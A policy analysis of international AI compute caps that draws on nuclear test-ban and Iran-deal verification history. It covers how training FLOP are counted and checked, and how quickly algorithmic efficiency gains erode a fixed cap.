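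They would also have to decide which arguments could justify raising the cap. An exporting country gains little by refusing to sell something its rivals can buy elsewhere, so availability was a reasonable argument for raising the MTOPS limit. It is a poor argument for raising a safety cap, because a training run does not become less dangerous when the chips for it get cheaper. The export limits became too strict as ordinary computers got faster. Cheaper chips would likewise bring more developers up against a compute cap, but better algorithms would also let them build more capable models without exceeding it.

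### The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in July 1974, banned underground nuclear tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT. Both governments said they would respect the limit from 1976, but the treaty did not enter into force until December 1990. For most of that time the Americans had to estimate Soviet yields from seismic stations outside the Soviet Union.

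Seismologists express the size of the seismic signal from an underground explosion as a magnitude, *m*, and estimate the yield, *Y*, from an equation of the form *m* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *Y*. The slope *b* is roughly 0.75. The constant *a* depends on the geology of the test site and the rock that the waves pass through, and analysts find it by recording explosions of known yield.

American analysts could calibrate their estimates against many tests of known yield in Nevada, but the rock deep beneath Nevada is hotter than the rock beneath the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan and absorbs more of the seismic signal. A Soviet test therefore registered a higher magnitude than an American test of the same size. If analysts left a difference of 0.3 uncorrected, they would overestimate the Soviet yield by a factor of 10 to the power 0.3/0.75, or about 2.5, and a test at the Threshold Test Ban Treaty's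 limit of 150 kilotons would look like one of about 375 kilotons.

American analysts applied a correction but disagreed about its size. Even after correction, the government put the uncertainty at about a factor of two with 95 per cent confidence, so a test of exactly 150 kilotons might measure anywhere from 75 to 300. If a state carried out ten tests at the limit, random errors of that size would make about five appear to break the treaty, and the largest estimate would typically be near 260 kilotons.

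In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the Soviet Union had probably violated the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests, although it admitted the evidence was ambiguous. Moscow denied it, and many seismologists outside government thought the yield estimates were too high. The CIA revised its method in 1986 and lowered its estimates. Two years later Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the overall pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with the limit.

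The 1974 treaty partly addressed this problem by requiring each side to give the other geological data about its test sites and the yields of some past explosions, so that analysts could work out *a* properly. But the exchange would begin only after ratification, and the Reagan administration would not ratify until verification improved.

The two governments dealt with this by letting each other's scientists take measurements at their test sites. In 1988 they held a joint experiment, with one explosion in Nevada and one in Kazakhstan. The American method used a cable in a hole near the bomb. The expanding shock wave crushed the cable, and electronic pulses recorded how fast it shortened, which gave the speed of the shock wave and hence the yield. American officials put the uncertainty at about 30 per cent. In the ten-test example, that would lower the largest estimate to about 185 kilotons.

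A new protocol in 1990 gave each side the right to make such measurements on the other's territory when a planned test exceeded 50 kilotons. The treaty then entered into force, but the Soviet Union had carried out its last test two months earlier, so the Americans never used these rights on a Soviet explosion.

For AI, the most useful part of this history is the calibration. Two states that test models under different conditions could first test the same model, measure how far their scores differ, and correct for the difference before either accuses the other of exceeding a limit. They could also agree in advance on how to treat small overshoots. The United States and the Soviet Union had an understanding that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, because weapon designers could not predict yields exactly.

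AI reviewers would lack two advantages that the seismologists had. Instruments around the world can detect a large nuclear test, while a training run produces no signal from which outsiders could estimate its size nearly as well. The seismologists were also estimating a single true yield, whereas a model's performance depends on how testers use it, so a better-equipped team may honestly get a higher score from the same model.

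### Breakout time in the Iran deal

In July 2015 Iran reached a nuclear agreement with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany. The negotiators chose its several numeric limits as a set, so that Iran would need about a year to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for a bomb. They called this interval breakout time. American officials estimated it at two to three months before the deal, and wanted a year so that other governments would have time to respond.

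Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and a bomb normally uses uranium with about 90 per cent. Centrifuges raise the concentration step by step. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units, and they can calculate how many units a job requires from the concentrations at the start and finish. Breakout time is then roughly

*T* = *W* / (*n* × *s*)

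where *W* is the work still to be done, *n* is the number of centrifuges and *s* is the work one centrifuge does in a year.

For ten years, the deal allowed Iran to enrich with no more than 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type, the IR-1, which limited *n*. Restrictions on developing and installing better machines limited *s*. For 15 years, Iran could enrich uranium only to 3.67 per cent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it, weighed as uranium hexafluoride gas. These limits kept *W* high, because most of the work of making weapon-grade uranium comes at the beginning, when the concentration is low.

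A rough calculation shows why both the stockpile and the enrichment level mattered. It assumes that a bomb needs 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the benchmark international inspectors use, and that an IR-1 centrifuge provides 0.9 separative work units a year.

| Starting material | Work needed (units) | Time with 5,060 IR-1s |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 5,400 | 14 months |
| The permitted 300 kg, then natural uranium | 4,400 | 12 months |
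| Unlimited uranium at 3.67 per cent | 1,500 | 4 months |
| Unlimited uranium at 60 per cent | 60 | 5 days |

(The leftover uranium is assumed to contain 0.3 per cent uranium-235 when the feed is natural, 0.7 per cent when it is 3.67 per cent, and 20 per cent when it is 60 per cent.)

The negotiators could have reached the same one-year breakout time with other combinations of stockpile and centrifuge limits. For instance, doubling the permitted stockpile would have cut breakout time to about nine months, and reducing the centrifuges to about 4,000 would have brought it back to a year.

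Analysts estimate breakout time, in months, from inspectors' counts of centrifuges and measurements of uranium's weight and enrichment. It is a distance measure, showing how far a country is from something it must not have. Other governments can see the time fall from twelve months to six and react before there is a bomb. But the estimate omits the time needed to turn the uranium into a working weapon, and it covers only the centrifuges and uranium that inspectors know about.

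That last limitation became more serious after the deal broke down. President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018. Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019 and started enriching uranium to 60 per cent in 2021. It also stopped allowing the deal's additional inspections, and in 2022 it removed monitoring cameras.

An older safeguards agreement still gave inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency access to Iran's declared enrichment plants, where they could measure the uranium and count the installed centrifuges. But they lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was manufacturing, so they could no longer rule out a store of machines elsewhere. After Israel and the United States attacked the enrichment sites in June 2025, inspectors could not verify the uranium stockpile either. The agency's estimate from just before the attacks was about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched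 to 60 per cent, enough for roughly nine bombs on the assumptions in the table.

Reviewers could use the same equation for AI. The time a state needs to train a prohibited model is the computation required divided by the combined speed of its chips, which inspectors can calculate by counting the chips and looking up the speed of each. An existing model would correspond to the enriched stockpile, because much of the computation is already done for a developer who starts from one. But unlike uranium, a model can be copied at almost no cost, so one leak could shorten the time for every state at once.

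The greater difficulty is with the numerator, the amount of work required. Physics determines the separative work needed for a bomb, so it will still be 5,400 units in 2035. But the computation needed for a given AI capability falls as algorithms improve. If it halves, every state's breakout time also halves, even if inspectors find no new chips. For a capability that no model has reached, nobody knows how much computation is needed even now.

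## Counting training compute and checking the count

Developers usually calculate the number of operations in a training run instead of counting them one by one. They work from either the model's design and the amount of data, or the machines used and how long they ran. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe both methods, because companies need a figure to compare with the AI Act's threshold. The guidelines also cover the harder question of what to include in the total.

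### Two ways to count

The first method uses the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and the number of tokens (the words and word fragments the model trains on):

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

Here *C* is training compute in FLOP, *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens. To process one token, the model performs a multiplication and an addition for each parameter. Working out how to change each parameter afterwards takes about four more operations, for a total of about six per parameter per token.

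Meta reported that Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the total Meta reported.

The European Commission (2025) offers this formula only for some dense models, which use every parameter to process every token. Many recent models are sparse and use only a small share of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-R1-0528, a Chinese reasoning model, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. *How to update if pre-training is dead*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates its pretraining at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP on 15 trillion tokens, which matches the formula's result for 37 billion parameters. Entering all 671 billion would give 6 × 10²⁵, 18 times as much. The formula also omits the computation that relates each token to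 the others in the same passage, which is negligible for short passages but grows with their length.

The second method starts from the hardware:

*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

*N* is the number of chips, *L* is the number of seconds they ran, *H* is the peak speed of one chip, and *U* is utilisation, the share of that peak the chips achieved on average. An H100 can perform at most 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and a year has 31.5 million seconds. At 50 per cent utilisation, the 16 H100s that MIRI would leave unmonitored would complete about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP in a year, a quarter of MIRI's cap.

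Utilisation is the least certain input to the hardware formula, because it varies from run to run and no specification sheet lists it. Meta reported that Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million hours of H100 time. If utilisation is 50 per cent, as the European Commission assumes in its examples, the hardware formula gives 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 45 per cent more than the first method. The two agree only if the chips averaged about 35 per cent utilisation. A reviewer who has both the design figures and the machine records can check one against the other, and a large gap would be a reason to ask questions.

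The parties would also have to agree on what an operation is. The Commission counts all floating-point operations equally, whatever their precision. An 8-bit run therefore gets the same total as a 16-bit run, although the chips may finish the 8-bit run in half the time. The revoked American order also counted integer operations, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out, whereas the European threshold mentions only floating-point ones. The difference hardly matters while nearly all training uses floating-point arithmetic, but a treaty meant to last should probably use the broader American wording.

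### What outsiders can estimate

Under the European guidelines, companies may use either method if they believe the result is accurate to within 30 per cent. They report it to two significant figures and explain how they reached it. The 30 per cent margin means that two honest developers with identical runs could report totals that differ by a factor of almost 1.9, because one could be 23 per cent too low and the other 43 per cent too high. With a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, reviewers couldn't be sure whether a run with a reported total between 7.7 × 10²³ and 1.4 × 10²⁴ had exceeded it.

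According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of the most resource-intensive systems. Without those figures, outsiders have to guess to complete either formula. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* calls the industry "systemically opaque" about training compute.

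*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on how much they disclose, also found that training compute is among the subjects they disclose least about. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of that fall may come from changes to the index, which added indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, but the finding about compute doesn't depend on comparing the two years.

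Independent researchers can still roughly estimate how much compute went into training a model. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* listed over 30 publicly announced models that Epoch believed had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by June 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* instead estimates OpenAI's total computing stock from the total data-centre power capacity the company has disclosed. But a company's total stock is weak evidence of how much of it went into one model.

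Errors in these estimates multiply, so an outsider who knows the parameter and token counts only to within a factor of two each could be wrong about the total by a factor of four. Reviewers could still use such an estimate to identify the developers near the frontier, and so know whom to ask, but they could not use it to show that a particular run broke a cap unless the run exceeded the cap many times over.

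### Which operations belong to a model

Two states with perfect records would still report different totals if they disagreed about which compute counts toward a model. *Training Compute Thresholds* noted in 2024 that no standard counting method existed. For models near or above the systemic-risk threshold, the general European rule is that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and must count any that directly changes its parameters. The European Commission also classifies particular cases in a list that it says may change.

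| Computation | European treatment |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and all later training by the same provider | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data, including data the developer throws away | Counts |
| Training that produced weights the developer merged or started from | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data that anyone can obtain | Need not count |
| Experiments and failed attempts that only taught researchers something | Need not count |
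| Training a larger model that the new model learns from | Need not count |
| Training reward models and other helper models | Need not count |
| Evaluations and safety tests | Need not count |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | Need not count |

Including experiments in the count can change which of two models used more compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-4.5's final training run very likely used more compute than GPT-5's. It adds that OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 when experiments are included, because the company's projected spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* cites media accounts that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, so the European rule leaves out at least one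 developer's largest use of compute.

There is a good argument for leaving experimental compute out of the count, because an experiment often informs several later models and any division between them would be arbitrary. But it is not always obvious which compute to leave out. Under the general rule, a run that crashes and resumes from a saved copy counts in full, because the early part shaped the final parameters, while a run that researchers abandon does not count. The Commission requires providers to document their assumptions, and a treaty could have them list abandoned runs in the same document without adding those runs to the total.

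Distillation from a larger model produces the widest disagreement. Suppose a developer in Arden trains a model with 1 trillion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The model then generates 1 trillion tokens of training text. Each token requires only a forward pass, at two operations per parameter, so generating the text takes 2 × 10¹² × 10¹², or 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer then trains a second model, with 100 billion parameters, on 10 trillion tokens that include this text, which takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

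| Accounting rule | Total for the smaller model (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Its own training only | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| European rule, if the text stays private | 8 × 10²⁴ |
| Everything, including the larger model | 6.8 × 10²⁵ |

Epoch AI leaves open whether a small model's compute total should include the compute used to train the larger model that generated its synthetic data. Counting the larger model's compute twice would do little harm under a ceiling, because nobody adds pledges together and reviewers would still identify the highest total correctly. However, every small model trained on a frontier model's output would then count as frontier-sized, even if it did little more than summarise emails. A developer who used another company's model may also not know how much compute went into it.

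The European guidelines don't mention reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Adjusting the parameters certainly counts as training compute. It is less clear whether generating the attempts counts, because the model does this by running forwards, as it does when it answers a user. If it makes eight attempts and learns from one, each token in the attempt it keeps has taken about 22 operations per parameter, with two for each of the eight attempts and six for the training. A state that counted only the training would report six. The Commission's treatment of private synthetic data suggests that all eight attempts should count, since it includes data the developer discards. California's SB 53 names reinforcement learning, but a treaty would also need to say whether the attempts count.

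*Training Compute Thresholds* proposes the simpler solution of counting only pretraining. It gives three reasons: the scaling laws that link compute to performance describe pretraining, fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 per cent, and developers repeat fine-tuning so often that remeasuring would be impractical. The second reason is now weaker. According to Epoch AI, developers used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training until new methods for training reasoning models appeared around September 2024. It cites one estimate that compute for reasoning post-training could then grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute would rise from 1 per cent of pretraining compute to match it in eight months, and Epoch AI expected the growth to run into limits within about a year.

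The European Commission counts all of the original provider's later training toward the same model, so the model's total can keep growing after release, and a model that passed one review could exceed the limit at the next. Models that other companies modify need a rule too. The Commission makes an outside company responsible for a modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. It chose a relative test because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute.

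For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the training compute is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than the AI Act's threshold for a whole model. That may be acceptable for a rule about who is responsible for paperwork, but it would be far too generous under a cap. This is one reason to prefer MIRI's separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training, or a total of all the compute anyone has used to train the weights.

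Arden, Brell and Corso could each count the compute used in the same fully recorded training run under their own rules, then publish the conversion between their counts. This would show how much their rules differ before any dispute arises.

### Capability outside the count

An accurate total can still mislead reviewers, because capability also depends on how developers train a model after pretraining and how people run it. The clearest case is GPT-5, which outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, such as coding and search, probably with less training compute. Epoch AI attributes this to post-training and estimates that reasoning methods let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its illustration, a developer who would once have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get an equally good model for $20 million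 and $2 million, which would cut the training count by a factor of nine.

Epoch AI calls the tenfold figure a rough estimate that is based on limited data and varies with the benchmark, but the wider pattern supports it. Most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute, while the largest training runs were growing about fivefold a year. Some of the largest models, such as Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly beat rivals. Reviewers who looked only for the biggest run in those years would often have examined the wrong model. Epoch AI expected this to be temporary and thought OpenAI would return to larger runs for its next flagship once it had learned to scale post-training.

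A broad count of training compute includes post-training, though only as a small item, but leaves out inference entirely. It therefore misses the compute used when a developer lets a finished model reason for longer, samples many answers and keeps the best, or connects the model to tools and a memory. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) finds no provision on inference in the European thresholds, the revoked American ones, or Britain's emerging rules.

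Ansari writes that a capability needing 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass may need only 10²⁴ in one that reasons at length or samples repeatedly, but he offers this as an illustration, without a measurement behind it. *Training Compute Thresholds* cites two studies from 2023, one of them on trading training compute for inference compute, and reports gains worth up to 5 to 20 times the training compute. Those gains cover post-training enhancements in general, and the studies predate today's reasoning models. Epoch AI's tenfold estimate is more recent but also combines two effects, because reasoning models are trained differently and write much longer answers. So there is reasonable evidence that better post-training and more inference compute can together replace about nine tenths of the training compute on some tasks, but the hundredfold reduction in Ansari's example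 remains a conjecture.

Adding inference to the training total would not solve this. A model performs about two operations per active parameter for each token it generates, so a model of DeepSeek-R1's size needs about 7.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to produce 10,000 tokens of reasoning. One H100 at peak speed could do that in less than a second. A thousand attempts at the same problem would take 7.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which would add less than a millionth to the model's training total. If reviewers instead added up inference across all users, they would mostly be measuring the model's popularity. A limit on inference would have to use a different unit, such as operations per task.

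### Checking a count across borders

Today's rules rely on developers' own reports. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the European, American and British approaches and found that none had an independent technical way to confirm the reported figures. The European Commission has been able to demand information and impose fines since August 2026, but it must keep trade secrets confidential, so other governments will not see what companies tell it.

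Ansari rates 20 proposed mechanisms by technical readiness. His top grade, "currently deployable", means that the technology works, not that any treaty body uses it.

| Method | What it could tell reviewers | Readiness in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' billing and usage records | Which customer used how many chips, and for how long | Deployable; providers already keep them |
| On-site inspection | Number and type of chips | Deployable; needs an agreement on access |
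| Power monitoring | Roughly how much computing a site does | Deployable for rough detection |
| Chip register | Who owns each chip and where it should be | Near-term |
| Location checks by signal delay | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term |
| Attestation of a whole training run | What program ran, and how much computing it used | Needs research |
| Tamper-resistant operation counters | Number of operations on each chip | Needs research |

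Inspectors who count chips and note their type learn *N* and *H* in the hardware formula. A register that tracked each chip from the factory to the data centre and finally to the scrapyard would make the count easier to trust. Such a register is more practical than it sounds because few factories make these chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* estimates that one company, TSMC of Taiwan, manufactures about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones.

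A register entry is only useful if the chip is at the recorded location. Trusted servers could check this by sending the chip a coded challenge and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within a thousandth of a second proves the chip is no more than 150 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a system with several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

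Electricity consumption gives a rough idea of *L* and *U*, because chips draw much more power when they are busy. Suppose each H100 and its share of the cooling and other equipment draw 1.4 kilowatts. A site that uses 100 megawatts could then run about 71,000 H100s, which would complete 10²⁶ FLOP in 33 days at 50 per cent utilisation. If the power record shows that the site ran at that level for only two weeks, reviewers can be fairly confident that it did not produce a run of that size. But the same site would exceed MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in eight hours. With a cap that low, reviewers could hardly ever clear a large data centre from its power record alone, and inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing.

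Reviewers can't identify AI training from power use alone, because climate simulations and other heavy computing look similar. Combining power data with network traffic and activity inside the chips works better. In one set of tests that Ansari describes, software used such signals to recognise AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. Those tests took place in a cooperative setting, and even at that accuracy a provider with 10,000 jobs would misclassify about 500. No published study gives a false alarm rate for detecting training from power use, so reviewers would not know how much weight to give an alarm. The UN board suggests fitting data centres with power meters and bandwidth monitors that detect tampering, but notes that these could not show anything about the computation itself.

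Inspections and meters cannot show which operations belong to which model. Cloud providers could help, because they know which customer rented the chips. Under a reporting scheme that the UN board considers technically feasible, a developer would notify its government or an international body before a large run, and the provider would check that notice before granting access to the chips. The scheme would work less well for developers who own their data centres, because the provider and the developer would be the same company.

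Attestation is meant to close this gap with proof from the hardware. The H100 already has a protected area that can issue a signed statement about the software it runs, using a key fixed in the chip at manufacture. But the implementations Ansari reviewed did not work across many chips at once, and frontier training uses thousands. Alternatively, the developer could save copies of the model at intervals, along with a record of the data used in between. A verifier could then repeat a few randomly chosen stretches of training and check whether they lead from one saved copy to the next. Researchers have described such protocols but have not yet shown that they are secure and efficient enough for this purpose.

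The H100 also has counters that record the operations it performs. Its designers intended them for finding faults, so they offer little protection against a dishonest owner. Even a secure counter would not produce the figure that European companies report, because it would include all the operations the guidelines exclude. For example, developers often discard intermediate results to save memory and recalculate them later. If they did this for the entire model, each token would take eight operations per parameter instead of six, and an honest company's counter would read a third higher than its declaration. Reviewers would need either a counting rule that matches the counter or an agreed way to subtract the excluded operations.

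Experts disagree sharply about how soon trustworthy hardware could arrive. The UN Scientific Advisory Board collected estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. Ansari cites a forecast that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the mechanisms, and that it would take four more years before enough of the world's chips contained them. If that work began in 2027, it would finish between 2032 and 2035. The first stocktake on the five-year Paris schedule would probably have to rely on declarations, providers' records and inspectors who count chips.

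## How fast efficiency gains weaken a fixed compute cap

Even if reviewers could count every operation, a fixed compute cap would allow more capable models as algorithmic efficiency rises. To compare runs from different years, researchers use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the factor by which efficiency has improved since a base year. If efficiency triples between 2026 and 2027, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 2027 has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the amount developers would have needed in 2026 to train an equally capable model.

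Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains effective compute with a line on a graph that shows capability rising with training compute. Better software moves the line to the left, so developers need less compute to reach any given level of capability. The size of the shift is the efficiency gain. The simple version of this picture assumes that small and large runs gain by the same factor. If large runs gain more, as some evidence suggests, a low cap would weaken more slowly than that assumption implies.

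### How a cap loses its force

Suppose efficiency grows by a factor *g* each year. After *t* years, a cap of *C* permits what

*C* × *g*ᵗ

permitted at the start. Measured in base-year terms, the cap's worth doubles every log 2 / log *g* years, and it grows by a factor *R* in log *R* / log *g* years.

The table applies this to MIRI's proposed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, using researchers' estimates of yearly efficiency gains. The right-hand column shows how long it would take before training within the cap could achieve what took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start. That amount is five times the level where California's reporting duties begin.

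| Yearly gain | Cap's worth doubles every | Cap's worth reaches 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP after |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 7.6 months | 5.7 years |
| 6× | 4.6 months | 3.5 years |
| 10× | 3.6 months | 2.7 years |
| 16× | 3.0 months | 2.2 years |
| 60× | 2.0 months | 1.5 years |

If the parties reviewed the cap every five years, as under the Paris Agreement, the effective compute it allows would have grown 243-fold by the first review at the slowest of these rates, 3× a year, and almost 7,800-fold at 6× a year.

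A cap would still slow progress, because the compute that developers use is growing too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that growth at about fivefold a year for the most compute-intensive models, and the efficiency gain at two- to sixfold a year. With a threefold efficiency gain, effective compute at the frontier grows fifteenfold a year. If a cap stopped training runs from growing, only the threefold efficiency gain would remain. Capability tends to rise with the logarithm of effective compute, and on that scale the cap would remove about 60 per cent of the growth. With a sixfold efficiency gain, it would remove slightly less than half.

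### Why the estimates range from 3× to 60×

The usual figure of a threefold efficiency gain a year comes from historical data. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) collected more than 200 results from tests of how well models published between 2012 and 2023 predicted the words in two standard collections of text. It then fitted an equation that separates improvement due to larger models and more data from improvement that came with time. It found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 2 to 22 months. This is a gain of 2.8× a year, with an interval of 1.5× to 64×.

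That study covers only pretraining, and its equation uses the same software quality for all developers at any given date, so the result is a kind of average. Anson Ho, who led the study and later wrote the Epoch AI article, now calls that assumption clearly false. He reports economist Parker Whitfill's criticism that the assumption could bias the estimate substantially in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

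A second team led by Ho used newer models and a broader measure of capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gave each model a single score based on its results in many tests, and related the score to compute like this:

*S* = *k* × ln *F* + *b*

*S* is the model's score, *F* is its training compute, *k* measures how much extra compute raises the score, and *b* reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, developers can reach the same score with ln *F* lower by Δ*b*/*k*, which divides the compute they need by exp(Δ*b*/*k*).

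To find *k*, the researchers needed models that differed in compute but not in method. They used three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, and got an average *k* of 0.168. They worked out *b* for the other models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable ones. The yearly efficiency gain is therefore exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6×.

The weak point is *k*, which depends on twelve models from one company. The Llama 2 models give a *k* of 0.20 and a yearly gain of 4×, while the Llama 3.1 models give 0.12 and 20×. Across the three generations, Ho and colleagues put the yearly gain at 1× to 50×. They are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to leave it out.

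They also estimated how fast best practice improved. The most capable model is not always the most efficient, because a developer can make up for less efficient methods by using more compute. When they tracked the models with the highest *b* at each date instead of those with the highest score, the estimated yearly gain rose to about 9×, with a range of 3× to 40×.

The same data give a second estimate of what a cap could achieve. Frontier scores have risen by about 0.55 units a year. The researchers expect efficiency gains alone to add about 0.3 units a year if training compute is held fixed, although the figure could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are about one unit apart, so developers would need around three and a half years to make that jump under a fixed cap, compared with two years at the recent pace.

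MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, gives the highest of the main estimates, but it measures something different from the others. It estimates how fast the compute needed to reach a capability level falls after a model first reaches it. Scher used compute estimates from Epoch AI and capability scores from an index that averages ten tests, for models released between 2023 and 2025. For each of a dozen capability levels, he took the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model and fitted a line to show how quickly that minimum fell. The median line gives a gain of 16× a year. An average using weights Scher chose himself gives 57×, which he rounds to 60×.

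Results for single levels range from 2× to about 30,000×, because each line passes through only a few models. In a more extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 with similar performance and roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extended over a year, that would be a gain of 5¹², or about 244 million×. The fivefold difference came from the two companies' different methods rather than from a month of algorithmic progress.

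Scher tested for this problem by removing influential models one at a time. When a critic on the forum LessWrong suggested that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B were driving the result, Scher left both out and again got a median of 16×, while the average fell to 44×. The critic accepted the correction but still thought the method overestimated progress, partly because developers of newer models train more deliberately for the tests. Even so, he forecast a fall of about 13× for the following year, close to Scher's 20×.

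Scher compares two Alibaba models, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The second appeared about seven and a half months later, took roughly a tenth of the training compute and scored higher. At that rate, the training compute needed for a given capability falls about 40× a year. The newer model writes out long reasoning before it answers, so some of its advantage comes from extra inference compute, which makes it more expensive to run. But the two models were also very close in capability before the training that added reasoning, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the whole saving.

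Price data suggest a lower rate. Scher cites a study that found the cost of reaching a given test score fell by 5× to 10× a year, or about 3× after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. He treats this as weak evidence against his figures because the study measures the cost of running models, not training them. His overall guess for catching up is 20× a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2× to 200×.

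| Estimate | Evidence | Whose progress it follows | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | All developers on average | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Many tests, with *k* from Llama models | The most capable models | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | The same | The most efficient models | 9× | 3× to 40× |
| Scher, 2025 | Index of ten tests, 2023–2025 | The cheapest model to reach each level | 16× to 60× | 2× to 200× around a guess of 20× |

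*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates efficiency gains of about 3.5× a year using a different measure, the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate includes gains from post-training, but its figure for how much compute contributes is based on only two model families, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1.

Ho's best guess, after reviewing this evidence for Epoch AI, is that efficiency improves about 10× a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2× to 50×. He admits he might give different numbers on a different day. Most of the evidence since 2023 is above 3× a year. Negotiators often hear 3× described as the standard rate, but if they planned on it, they would be choosing a rate near the bottom of the plausible range.

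### Better data and borrowed knowledge

None of these methods can separate better algorithms from better data. They compare compute with results, so anything that improves results without adding compute counts as an efficiency gain. Ho now thinks better data explains much of the gain. Developers have moved from raw web text to heavily filtered and often synthetic text, and the largest American companies spend billions of dollars on data. If he is right, a treaty that restricted research on algorithms but not improvements to data would do little to stop a compute cap from weakening.

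The researchers disagree more directly about whether to count distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the original model's ability with 3 per cent of the compute. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their 2025 estimate because they wanted to know what a final training run achieves without help from a larger model. Scher includes them because he expects developers to use existing models to train new ones whenever they can, and he sees no principled reason to exclude that help. He also notes that it is often unclear from public information which models developers distilled.

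Whether to count distillation when estimating how fast a cap weakens depends on what the agreement allows. Under MIRI's draft, developers could still use larger, older models to train smaller ones, so distillation should count. But it only helps the smaller models approach the larger model's level and, as Epoch AI notes, doesn't let anyone reach capabilities that no model has yet.

The high catch-up rates should therefore be temporary. Suppose the best model in the world was trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP when the cap of 10²⁴ began. With efficiency gains of 16× to 60× a year, developers under the cap could match it in about two years. After that they would have no better model to learn from, and the effective compute available under the cap would grow at the slower frontier rate. MIRI's research controls are meant to prevent the initial catch-up, at least in the runs that its inspectors monitor.

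### Gains that appear only at large scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the inventions behind the historical gain. At the rate Ho's first team found, efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team trained small models, removed known improvements and measured how much more compute the models needed to reach the same accuracy. Together, the improvements they tested increased efficiency by less than 10×. The total was still below 100× after they added improvements that other researchers had measured.

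The team then compared the transformer, which nearly all language models now use, with the LSTM, the previous standard, at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, so the transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run.

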